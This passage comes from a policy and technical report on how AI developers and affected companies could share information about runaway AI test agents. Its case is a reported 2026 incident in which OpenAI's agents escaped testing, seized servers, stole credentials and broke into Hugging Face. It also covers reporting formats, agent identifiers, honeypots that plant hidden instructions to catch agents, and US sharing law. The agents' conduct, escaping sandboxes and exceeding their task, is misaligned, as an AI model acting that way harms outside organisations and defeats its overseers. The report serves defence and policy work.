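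A private version could include more detail. STIX lets the sender label individual fields, so OpenAI could mark the incident description as clear and the name of the Organization 1 account as amber in the same report.

### An attacker without malicious intent

The example lists the agents as a tool rather than a threat actor because OASIS defines threat actors as individuals, groups or organizations "believed to be operating with malicious intent". OpenAI's agents were none of these, and OpenAI had not meant them to attack anyone.

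The specification isn't entirely consistent, since its list of motives for a threat actor includes "accidental", which describes a non-hostile actor who does harm by mistake, such as a well-meaning but badly trained employee. A laboratory could therefore enter its agent as a threat actor with an accidental motive. A careful analyst would understand this, but a program that sorts records by type would file the agent with the hostile actors, as CraftedSignal did. Elastic calls OpenAI's models the "adversary" but also counts OpenAI as a victim, because the agents had exploited OpenAI's own systems.

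OASIS defines a tool as legitimate software that attackers can use. That definition fits a language model fairly well and doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. The tool object has a field for the version, and a tool can "target" an organization.

If the agents are recorded as a tool, the record also has to show who was using it. OASIS provides a "uses" link from a threat actor or a campaign to a tool, but none from an ordinary organization. To connect OpenAI with its agents, the sender must choose the vague "related to" or make up a new link. "Related to" could mean that OpenAI trained the agents, ran them or was attacked by them, and all three are true here. There is also no "uses" link from a tool to an attack pattern. The resulting graph shows software aimed at Hugging Face, but not who ran it, what they asked it to do, or that it went beyond its task.

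The other objects also have problems. An identity can describe a computer system without implying intent, but OASIS defines only one link from an identity, to its location. A campaign can record an objective, but OASIS intends it for attacks. ServiceNow's *Threat actors*, a guide for users of the company's software, describes infrastructure in STIX as systems and services meant to support an attack. By that definition, the Modal customer's hijacked application would appear to be one of the attacker's resources. A "compromises" link could correct that impression, but it has to start from a campaign or a threat actor, so the sender would still have to use one of the objects they were trying to avoid.

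On July 16, Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but not who was behind it, so a STIX grouping would have suited its report best. OASIS offers this object for ongoing investigations, and the sender can mark the contents as suspicious activity without naming an actor. If Hugging Face had instead named a criminal group, OpenAI could later have attached an "opinion" object, which lets one organization disagree with another's record and explain why, but some recipients might already have acted on the original.

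### Fields that an agent report needs

These details should go in the incident object, but in STIX 2.1 that object is what OASIS calls a stub, with only a name, a description and the general links that any object can have. A laboratory could put everything in the description for people to read, but software could not reliably search that text for every incident involving a particular model.

| Field | Why the recipient needs it | Closest place in STIX 2.1 |
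|---|---|---|
| Model and exact version | To check whether it uses the same model | A tool's name and version |
| Task given to the agent | To guess which files the agent wanted | A campaign's objective or a threat actor's goals |
| Safeguards disabled | To judge whether the public version might do the same | None |
| Limits the agent was meant to keep to | To see which barrier failed | None |
| Run identifier | To let the laboratory find the right log | A reference to an outside record |
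| Whether anyone has stopped the agent, and when | To know whether it might come back | The date a campaign or threat actor was last seen |
| What became of copied data | To decide whom else to warn | None |

Information about stopping the agent should have its own field. OpenAI's agents last acted at Hugging Face on July 13 but kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until July 19. A "last seen" date of July 13 would have been accurate for Hugging Face, but it would have wrongly suggested that the agents had stopped.

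Under OASIS's rules, a group of companies could add the missing fields to the incident object, which OASIS recommends as a starting point for extensions, or define a new object for AI agents that links to the people who ran them and the organizations they reached. The group could not remove malice from the definition of a threat actor, because extensions may not change existing objects. Software that does not recognize an extension will probably ignore it, so one laboratory's private extension would be of little use.

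Mittelsteadt and colleagues want companies to agree on a standard for alerts about hostile agents before their practices become hard to change. Each alert would include the exact version of the model, the method the attacker used to get around its safeguards, the software that coordinated the agents, and how much of the work was automated. The standard would also define terms such as "AI agent". They suggest that an industry body such as the Agentic AI Foundation lead the work at first and that an established standards organization take over later. Reports about a laboratory's errant agent would need only a few more fields, so writing a separate standard for them would be wasteful.

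### Why some clues expire in hours

Any attacker can change domains and addresses, but the July agents did so especially quickly. According to Elastic, which drew on the two companies' public accounts, the agents used many short-lived machines and kept moving the channel that carried their instructions and files. The channel ran through public services, including sites for sharing text and datasets on Hugging Face itself. Blocking the address of a machine that no longer exists has no effect, and blocking a popular public service mainly inconveniences a company's own staff.

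Security professionals use the Pyramid of Pain to rank indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes and network addresses are at the bottom, and methods are at the top. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect capable agents to change the bottom layers almost at will, so their alert standard gives those layers low priority. They cite a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that 79 percent of the attacks it detected in 2025 used no malware, which means those attacks left no malicious file to hash.

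Elastic advises defenders to look instead for a few results that an intruder can hardly avoid:

- A program that normally processes data suddenly opens a command line or downloads software.
- A process collects passwords and keys from files or system settings.
- Somebody uses those credentials in an unusual way or from an unfamiliar place.
- A newly created program contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data.

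An agent can carry out each of these steps in many ways, but it will struggle to steal and use credentials without taking at least some of them. STIX can express such a sequence because a pattern can require one event to follow another within a set time, such as 300 seconds. Elastic sells software that detects such activity and used mock data to replay the July intrusion, so its rules still need to be tested against the real logs.

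Hugging Face's staff also noticed behaviors that pointed to an agent. It repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skillful commands with malformed ones, and left encryption keys behind. Some of its searches contained text from the benchmark it was working on. Elastic recommends using these behaviors to help interpret alerts, not to decide what to block, which seems right because many human programmers also run a command twice.

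Mittelsteadt and colleagues are probably too dismissive of the bottom of the pyramid when the aim is to find out whose agent was involved. The clues that linked the two July investigations would have blocked very little by then, because the agents had lost access a week earlier. But very few intruders had left traces of OpenAI's package server, whereas a description of the agents' behavior would have fitted many. A good report therefore needs both specific traces and a description of behavior, with a short validity period for anything meant for blocking and a much longer one for anything meant for searching old logs.

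### Comparing stolen credentials without revealing them

Stolen credentials are excellent evidence that two organizations are looking at the same intruder, but they are awkward to share because anyone who receives a working credential can use it. If the credential belongs to the organization receiving the report, as the Hugging Face tokens did, the sender can send it through a secure channel so that the owner can cancel it. The Organization 1 account was harder to handle because it belonged to a third party and both companies had come across it.

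Two companies in that position could compare ordinary hashes of their credentials. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that nobody can directly reverse, and the same text always gives the same string. But an outsider who gets the list of hashes can hash millions of likely passwords and see which ones match.

A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret. In the usual version, called HMAC, each company computes

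tag = HMAC(K, credential)

where K is a long random key that only the two companies know. The comparison then takes four steps:

1. The companies agree on a new key for this investigation, over a channel they trust.
2. Each company computes a tag for every stolen credential it has found, taking care to write the credentials in exactly the same way. (A stray space would change the whole tag.)
3. They exchange the tags and look for any that appear on both lists.
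4. For each match, both companies look up the credential in their own records.

A company that finds no match learns very little beyond how many credentials the other company has. An outsider who steals the list of tags can't test guesses without the key.

Because both companies have the key, each can still test guesses against the other's tags. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lowercase letters, and a computer that tries a billion a second would try them all in three and a half minutes. The same computer would need about 10²² years for a token with 128 random bits. The method is therefore safe for the long random tokens that programs use, but rather weak for passwords that people choose. For those passwords, the companies could compare only the account names, or they could divide the work between an ISAC and a CERT. The ISAC would give the key to its members, who would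 send their tags to the CERT for comparison. Neither organization could then test guesses alone, because the ISAC would have only the key and the CERT only the tags.

This also works even if the two companies don't know about each other. On July 16, Hugging Face could have sent in tags for the credentials it knew the intruder had taken. OpenAI could have checked any credentials it found against those tags without either company announcing anything. But OpenAI would first have needed to look in the storage account, which it did only on July 20.

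### How to tell whose agent it is

An affected organization would not need such detective work if the agent identified itself. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group on this, Web Bot Auth. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of digital keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a known web address. Its software uses the private key to sign each request the agent sends to a website. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature, which nobody can forge without the private key.

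A valid signature lets the website identify which company to contact, but not necessarily which agent was involved. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that the version from Cloudflare, a large internet services company, shows only which organization an agent represents. A company with 10,000 agents would still have to search its logs to find the right agent.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want each agent to carry its own identifier, along with details of the model, the people responsible for the agent and what it is allowed to do. A registry would confirm that the identifier is genuine and still valid. In their example, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer and then starts requesting the patient's past records, which its listed permissions don't cover. The insurer blocks the agent, warns the health sector's ISAC and calls the hospital, where the security team discovers that a malicious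 prompt has hijacked the agent. Identifiers would help most in cases like this, because a hijacked agent usually keeps its credentials.

The authors recommend starting with hospitals, banks and other critical infrastructure, probably by law. Dozens of incompatible identifier schemes already exist, and an organization can't read an identifier in a format it doesn't support. Identifiers also work badly when an agent uses an ordinary web browser, because its requests look like a person's. The authors cite a study in which 6 of 30 web-browsing agents imitated human traffic.

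Requests from an escaped test agent will probably carry neither a signature nor an identifier. The operator's software adds these to requests that leave by the approved route, and an escaped agent has found another one. A test that should have no internet access has no approved route. OpenAI's agents ran part of their attack through a Modal customer's application and used other people's accounts, so any identity attached to those requests would have been a victim's. An agent that steals signing keys could impersonate a victim on purpose.

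If most legitimate agents carried identifiers, defenders could look more closely at automated traffic without them. They still would not know whether they were dealing with a criminal's open-weight model or a laboratory's accident.

The July agents' searches contained benchmark text, which suggests a cruder method that might work better. A laboratory could put a unique, meaningless phrase in the instructions for each test and give national CERTs a list of its phrases. An affected organization that found one in its logs could ask a CERT which laboratory it belonged to. The method would work only if the agent repeated the phrase outside the test, which nobody can count on, and a criminal who learned a phrase could use it to blame the laboratory. But it would cost almost nothing, and it would not depend on which route the agent took out of the test environment.

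### Decoys built for agents

Defenders can also try to get an unidentified agent to reveal itself by setting up a honeypot, which is a decoy such as a fake server or password. A honeypot has no legitimate use, so anyone who touches it is worth investigating. In a May 2026 study, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose honeypots for AI agents. These would look like resources an agent might seek, such as spare computing power or cloud credentials, and would contain traps that work on language models.

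Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, adapted an existing decoy server to detect AI agents by adding hidden instructions to the text that visitors see. A language model may follow the instructions, while a person or an ordinary program would ignore them. The server also times the replies, because agents respond much faster than people. By early 2026 it had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible agents. Three passed both tests, or about one confirmed agent for every seven million attempts. The server received only a tiny share of the world's internet traffic, mostly from people and programs scanning for easy targets, so this rate is a poor guide to how often agents attack valuable targets.

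A honeypot might also help identify an agent's operator or developer. One proposal is to persuade the agent to reveal its instructions, which could name its task or operator. If the developer puts a hidden statistical mark in the model's text, as Google can with SynthID-Text, the honeypot's owner might be able to identify the developer. Both ideas are largely untested on real intruders, and a capable agent could learn to spot honeypots or slow its replies to pass for a person.

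The study gives rough costs for several kinds of decoy, most of them designed for human attackers:

| Decoy | Setup | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fake credentials and files that raise an alarm | $50 | $1,200 |
| Ready-made decoy servers and devices (Thinkst Canary) | $600 | $4,000–5,000 |
| A bundle of decoy network services (T-Pot) | $300–2,200 | $13,000–14,000 |
| Palisade's honeypot for agents | $8,000 | $2,000 |
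| A full Linux system for studying intruders | $67,000–115,000 | $61,000–120,000 |

Amazon's MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoys, or honeypots, costs an estimated $11 million to $30 million a year. A university department could afford Palisade's, and the paper recommends that organizations already running honeypots add similar tests for agents. It also calls for governments and charities to fund research, because few companies will buy protection against attackers they have never seen.

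Alerts would go first to the decoy owner's security team. Because each decoy detects so little, the authors also want owners to pool their data through the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which they propose for AI developers and cloud companies. The exchange would pass warnings to affected organizations and ISACs. Unlike an ISAC, it would have a duty to protect non-members as well.

Their model is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to share evidence of online fraud. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60 percent of what it shares is new to the recipient. Fraud is easier to share evidence about, however, because members don't have to report themselves.

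Pooled data can be wrong, sometimes because attackers falsify it deliberately. In one reported case, attackers used the web addresses of legitimate security companies in attacks on honeypots, and other defenders then blocked those companies. An exchange would need to check honeypot data before passing it on automatically, particularly if an agent can produce false trails faster than people can examine them.

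The simplest decoys may be the most useful against a runaway test. If Hugging Face had planted a fake token among the exposed ones that OpenAI's agents picked up on July 10, and an agent had tried it that morning, Hugging Face would have been alerted most of a day before it lost its first production secrets. It would still have had to find out who was running the agent.

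## The US information-sharing law and the reasons companies stay silent

A company's lawyers can stop its security team from sending even a well-designed report. In the United States, those lawyers will look first at the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects companies that share information about threats to computer systems. The Act was in force throughout the incidents of summer 2026 and will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

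### What a company may share

The Act relies on three definitions. (Congress moved them to another part of the US Code in 2022, as the amendment notes on Counsel Stack record, so the Act's own list of definitions now mostly points elsewhere.)

The law defines a *cybersecurity threat* as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the data in it. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and those that only violate a consumer product's terms of service.

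A *cyber threat indicator* is information necessary to describe or identify such a threat. The term covers more than the hostnames and file hashes that security teams usually mean by "indicator". It also includes software flaws, methods of getting past a security control, descriptions of stolen data, and any other attribute of a threat, unless another law forbids the company to disclose it.

A *defensive measure* is something, such as a firewall rule, that a company applies to a system to detect, prevent or limit a threat. Measures that damage or break into somebody else's system without consent don't count. For example, when Anthropic's research model left a remote-control script on a stranger's system, the Act would not have let Anthropic log in and delete it without the owner's consent.

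A company may share indicators and defensive measures with any other company or with the federal government, as long as the purpose is to protect computer systems. This permission overrides other laws. The law firm Wiley, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, considers that override critical to companies' willingness to share. Recipients must respect any lawful restriction the sender places on the information, so a Traffic Light Protocol label has slight legal backing in the United States.

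Before sharing, the company must remove any personal information that it knows is there and that isn't directly related to the threat. CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024) gives the example of a phishing email, where the sender's address and the malicious link can stay but the recipients' names should normally be removed. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could have shared the name of the storage account its agents hijacked, because the agents used it in the attack. Anthropic could describe the database its agent copied, but should leave out the rows.

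### An intrusion that nobody intended

None of these definitions requires a human attacker or a hostile motive. The Act does use the word "malicious", but in an unusually mild sense. "Malicious reconnaissance" is probing a system for weaknesses in connection with a known or suspected threat, and "malicious cyber command and control" is a method of unauthorized remote access. OpenAI's agents did both at Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get in, and Hugging Face had not authorized them, though a very careful lawyer might ask whose "effort" the break-in was, since nobody at OpenAI was trying to get in. The Act therefore fits an accidental attacker better than STIX does, because STIX defines a threat actor as malicious.

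The sender doesn't have to be the victim. Under the law, OpenAI could have told other laboratories on July 6 how its agents had taken over its package server, because that was a method of defeating a security control. The model's version, the task and the disabled safeguards probably count as attributes of the threat, since another laboratory would need them to recognize the same danger in its own tests. An explanation of who approved the test may fall outside the law's definition because it describes the company more than the threat.

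Some reports fit the law badly. If a model writes in its reasoning that it could attack a company but then does nothing, it has arguably taken no action on or through an information system. OpenAI's warning about a fake research center in Latin America concerned propaganda, which deceives readers without harming their computers. Distillation, in which one company trains a model on the output of another company's model, can look like ordinary use that breaks the terms of service.

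According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to add distillation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, warned in a November 20 report that the Act's age makes AI-specific threats difficult to report, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). That is a fair concern about distillation or a model's worrying reasoning, but it is less convincing for a break-in, because the definitions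 depend on what happened to the computer and not on who or what did it.

### What the protections leave exposed

The law protects companies that follow its rules. Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing itself. Companies can exchange indicators or help each other deal with a threat without violating antitrust law. The government can't release the shared information in response to a public-records request, and the sender keeps its attorney-client privilege.

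A company's protection against lawsuits depends on where it sends the information. If it shares with the government, it generally has to use the channel designated by the Department of Homeland Security to be protected. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the protection as stronger for that channel. A laboratory that sent its report to CAISI, the government's center for AI testing, might still be protected against records requests but not against lawsuits.

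These legal protections cover only the act of sharing information. If an affected organization sues because an agent deleted its records, the developer can't have the case dismissed by showing that it reported the intrusion promptly.

| What the developer does | Does the 2015 Act protect it? |
|---|---|
| Tells another laboratory which methods and servers its agent used | Yes |
| Sends the same information through the designated federal channel | Yes |
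| Sends it directly to another federal agency | Partly, but generally not against lawsuits |
| Agrees with a competitor to suspend a type of test | Doubtful |
| Runs a test from which an agent breaks into a company | No |
| Waits a month before warning that company | The Act creates no duty to share, but does not excuse a breach of another law or a contract |

Two provisions suit victims but create risks for a developer reporting on itself. The government may not use shared indicators to regulate the sender's "lawful activities", but the developer may not be able to show that its agent's intrusion was lawful. The government may also use the information to prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud. A bank that reports a thief presumably wants a prosecution, but a developer that reports its own agent is giving evidence about itself to people who could prosecute it.

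They would have difficulty winning such a case now. CyberScoop reporter Johnson (2026) explains in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a specific intent to enter a computer without authorization. In many of the recent cases, no human asked the agent to hack anything. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the law to make AI developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. If Congress did that without also changing the 2015 Act, an honest report could become the best evidence against the company that wrote it.

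A civil claim for carelessness doesn't require intent. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors relying on existing law, told a House hearing on December 2 that people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He argued that the law can require them to do that work with reasonable care. The most useful parts of an incident report would also be the most damaging in such a lawsuit, because another laboratory and the affected organization's lawyer both want to know which safeguards were off and which barrier failed. The Act protects the shared report but not the facts behind it, so the lawyer can usually demand the underlying logs even without the report, but could use a clear report to work out which logs to request.

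### Two lapses and a deadline

Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term and has since renewed it for a few months at a time, mostly in government funding bills. The Act has lapsed twice, on dates listed in Bureaucracy Times.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026 | In force |
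| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to December 11, 2026 | In force |

The February renewal extended the law only to September 30 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

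A lapse does not make sharing illegal. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that information shared before the first lapse kept its protection, while new exchanges had none under the Act. Another firm, Wiley, reads the February renewal as retroactive to September 30, 2025, which would cover the gaps, but a lawyer advising a client in October 2025 could not have counted on that.

The lapses seem to have done less damage than many people feared. The Congressional Research Service warns that without the Act, the exchange of threat information between companies "may collapse". Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. Both lapses were short and everyone expected Congress to end them, so they are weak evidence of what permanent expiry would do. But Daniel's point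 about newcomers applies to AI developers, most of which have little history of exchanging threat intelligence. A bank with twenty years in an ISAC will probably keep sharing through a lapse, while a laboratory considering its first report about its own agent could easily justify waiting.

The summer of 2026 is better evidence of the Act's limits, because the Act was in force and companies still shared little. It would have covered OpenAI if the company had warned other laboratories on July 6 that agents had seized a server, and Hugging Face if it had passed the suspicious hostname to a trusted group on July 16. Neither company has said that fear of lawsuits held it back. OpenAI thought it had fixed an infrastructure problem, so it saw nothing to report, with or without legal protection.

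Congress had not renewed the Act by early December. Thirty-five business groups asked on November 1 for a ten-year extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). They want the extension included in the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House version of the bill includes it, but the Senate version does not.

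The main obstacle to a long renewal is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will not support one without a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is largely about past work at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which shares its initials with the Act. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of conflating the agency with the Act.

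Michael Garcia, a former government cybersecurity official, thinks Republican leaders could overrule Paul before the end of the year (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Another short extension looks more likely. Government funding runs out on the same day as the Act, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes a temporary funding bill lasting until February or March as the most likely outcome. Such a bill could also extend the Act, as earlier ones did. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Maggie Hassan, who is in line to replace Paul as chair, co-sponsored a plain ten-year renewal.

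### Why silence pays

Suppose two companies each know something about an attacker that the other doesn't. A company that shares what it knows loses 3 points to legal fees and embarrassment, and gains 1 point because the recipient may recognize the intruder. The recipient gains 5 points. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
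| **A stays silent** | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Companies A and B do better if both share than if neither does. But each gains 2 points by staying silent, whatever the other does, so neither shares. The total loss grows with the number of companies. If a hundred others would each gain 5 points from A's report, they miss out on 500 points in total when A stays silent, while A still gains 2.

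*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, 2003) analyzes a more realistic model in which each company also chooses how much to spend on security. Information from others lets a company reach the same level of security for less money, so sharing can benefit everyone even though each company then spends less. But each company would like to receive information without giving any. The paper concludes that without some added incentive, companies will go back on an agreement to share.

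Competition can give companies more reason to share information, according to *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose, 2005). The paper models two competing companies and finds that sharing is worth more when customers see their products as close substitutes. It also finds that larger companies benefit more, and that sharing information encourages spending on security and vice versa. By that logic, the leading AI developers should be good candidates for a sharing group, since they are large and sell similar products. But the model is about companies defending themselves against outsiders, so it may not apply to a developer whose agent has broken into somebody else's system.

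### When the report is a confession

A company that reports an ordinary attack may look careless, but people generally understand that the criminal is to blame. An AI developer that reports an attack by its own agent admits to being the source. If this raised the points a developer loses by reporting from 3 to 10 in the illustrative table, two developers that both share would each get 1 + 5 − 10 = −4. That is worse than the zero they get from silence, so a promise to share if the other does would no longer be enough to get them to report.

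The 2015 Act reduces only part of that downside. If the risk of a lawsuit over the sharing accounts for 1 of the 10 points and what the report reveals accounts for the other 9, the Act removes only the 1. According to Bureaucracy Times, the GAO's experts named uncertainty over liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. Renewing the Act would reduce the uncertainty about liability for sharing, but a developer would still have to worry about liability for the intrusion itself.

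Rivals are also among the people best placed to use the report. A useful description of an escaped agent may reveal that an unreleased model exists, how good it is at hacking and how the laboratory tests it. The sender can restrict how recipients use the information, and the Act requires them to comply. But a competitor's head of research would still know it, and it would be hard to prove that it influenced a decision.

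Antitrust law is another reason companies stay silent. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They argue that the companies' leaders broke the law by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, which they describe as an agreement among competitors. A laboratory's lawyers will not want it to hold private meetings with competitors about dangerous models, because plaintiffs could cite those meetings as further evidence of an agreement.

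This fear is probably exaggerated for ordinary indicators. The 2015 Act explicitly exempts them, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. OpenAI could safely have told Anthropic which flaw its agents used to get out. Agreements about what to do next are riskier. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23 by its own decision. If four laboratories agreed to stop theirs together, they could argue that they were helping one another limit a threat, which the Act allows, but a plaintiff could answer that they had agreed to slow down. The Act also does not protect exchanges of future competitive plans, so discussing when to resume testing an unreleased model could quickly become risky.

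Given these reasons for silence, it is surprising that companies disclosed so much in the summer of 2026. Anthropic even reported intrusions that the affected organizations had not noticed. A company that cared only about the points in the table would have kept quiet. Anthropic may have wanted to do the right thing, or feared that the story would leak. It also reported after OpenAI, which had less choice because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. OpenAI's announcement made disclosure easier for other laboratories, since one that searched its records and admitted what it found could now look responsible. This suggests that the first report is the hardest to get, and that later ones may need less persuasion than the table implies.

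### A free government channel

One remedy is CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing program, which lets companies and agencies exchange indicators directly between their computers at no charge. Participants sign an agreement, set up a server and connect it to their security equipment. Contributors get the 2015 Act's protections.

Few companies have contributed much. The Congressional Research Service notes that the program mainly distributes indicators from government agencies. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024) that the program had 304 participants in 2020 and 135 in 2022. The number of indicators fell by 93 percent over the same period, partly because one federal agency stopped contributing. In a report a year later, the inspector general found that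 the volume had recovered, but that a few participants accounted for the increase.

A single contributor can swing the total this far because the program counts records, and one automated feed can produce millions of them. The totals are therefore a poor guide to whether anyone is sharing information that is risky to reveal. The decline between 2020 and 2022 is more informative because the law did not change in those years. More than half of the participants left even though they had legal protection and a free connection.

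An AI developer would have little use for the program in any case. The developer could submit the name of a malicious package like the one Claude Mythos 5 published, but the program uses STIX records, which are poorly suited to describing a runaway agent. A mailing list would work better for warning six other laboratories about a faulty type of test.

### Members who have to contribute

The Cyber Threat Alliance is stricter. Its members, mostly companies that sell security products, must contribute a minimum amount of threat intelligence to stay in the group. The alliance scores their contributions so members can't meet the requirement with worthless material.

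This rule changes the result in the first version of the table. A company that stays silent loses access to the other's reports, so if B shares, A gets 3 points for sharing and 0 for silence, instead of 5. A now does better by sharing. If B stays silent, A still prefers silence, so the group has to get enough members contributing at the start. Visible contributions would help with that, as they did among the banks in the financial sector's center.

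The security company Trinity Cyber has been a member of the alliance for over a year. Brown (2026), the company's vice president of threat analysis, writes in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* that it contributes several thousand indicators a week. In return, it receives other members' indicators and some of their research before publication. Brown's enthusiasm is to be expected in a guest post on the alliance's blog, but the numbers suggest that a duty to contribute doesn't greatly burden such a company.

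Contributing is easy for Trinity Cyber because its indicators come from inspecting traffic for signs of attack. Sharing thousands of them a week does not embarrass the company and may even be good advertising. AI developers are in much the same position when they report customers like GTG-1002, so a contribution rule could work well for those cases, but it would work badly when developers have to report their own agents. A developer that would lose 10 points by filing such a report would rather leave the group, and if membership were voluntary, it could leave just when the group most needed to hear from it.

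A group of AI developers could ask each member to report every few months how many of its test runs it had searched for escaped agents, how it had searched them, and what it had found. Most of these reports would contain no incident, so members would lose little by sending them. Anthropic's search of its old test records would have been useful to other developers even if it had found nothing, because they could have copied the method. If a member stopped reporting, the others would probably ask why. Admitting an incident would still be painful, but a developer could no longer avoid it simply by never searching.

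### Protection for more than the sharing

The remaining option is to reduce what a developer risks by admitting the intrusion. One of the GAO's 16 policy options is long-term liability protection for sharing information. This would remove the repeated deadlines but might not cover anything new.

President Trump's AI task force discussed on November 12 how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and one of the task force's vice chairs, discussed progress on national standards that would cover how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The task force adopted no rule.

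The legal reassurance under discussion was for operators of critical infrastructure, who would mostly be victims and are already covered by the 2015 Act, while developers would get standards. That division is defensible, since the public has more sympathy for a hospital than for the laboratory whose agent broke into it. But the developer often knows about a break-in first, and the affected organization may not know about it at all.

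Full immunity for developers that report incidents would probably lead to more reports, but the affected organization would have to pay for the deleted records and the cleanup, and laboratories would have less reason to build test environments that agents can't escape. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs and prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence, while letting them bring a case with the logs and other records. The affected organization could still sue, and would be more likely to find out that it had grounds to do so.

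## The planned US sharing center for AI

Legal protection for sharing reports helps little if there is nobody to send them to. In July 2025 the US government proposed the AI-ISAC, a center for exchanging threat intelligence about AI. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have opened. The government has since created other bodies with overlapping roles, and researchers and industry groups disagree about how the center should be designed.

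The Hugging Face intrusion is a good test of the competing designs. On July 14, 2026, the day after its security team cut the agents off, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had been in its systems. OpenAI had the answer in its logs but had not looked for it. A useful center would have let Hugging Face ask whose agents they were and made sure that the question reached OpenAI.

### From the AI Action Plan to an unfinished memo

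The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan called on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to lead the creation of the AI-ISAC, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The center would share information about threats to AI security "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", which include water, finance and health care.

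Six months later, the center was still being planned. Nick Andersen, who runs CISA's cybersecurity work, told reporters on February 3, 2026 that it was a "pre-decisional memo" with a couple of options in it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He knew of no launch date. Officials were still working out how government and industry should share the leadership, and how to avoid duplicating what private groups already do.

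Who leads the AI-ISAC affects what companies will report. Companies trust an ISAC partly because it belongs to its members. If DHS ran the AI-ISAC, a laboratory that reported a problem with its own agent would be reporting itself to the government. Laboratories might be slow to ask one another awkward questions if they ran it themselves.

Andersen's remarks appear to be the latest official statement about the center. In May, Mittelsteadt and colleagues still described it as a proposal that might or might not gain momentum. A June bulletin from the security vendor Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) advises companies to monitor a "CISA AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" following an executive order, but a vendor's bulletin is weak evidence that the clearinghouse is running. The clearinghouse could take over part of the AI-ISAC's work, though it is unclear how the two are related.

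### The playbook CISA already had

Companies already had an official way to report AI incidents before the Action Plan. In January 2025, CISA (2025) released its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, mainly for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's program for working with companies and foreign governments. The playbook drew partly on two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to an AI security incident.

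Exercises can reveal practical problems before a real attack. Hugging Face discovered in the middle of its investigation that hosted models would not process its logs. An exercise that used real attack commands would probably have revealed this earlier. CISA could run another exercise in which a participating laboratory discovers that the intruder is its own agent. The playbook's checklist, with its profile of a "malicious actor", would not help that laboratory much.

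### ANCHOR-CI and the missing liability protection

For almost two decades, companies that run critical infrastructure met federal officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Trump administration abolished it in March 2025. Several industries then stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

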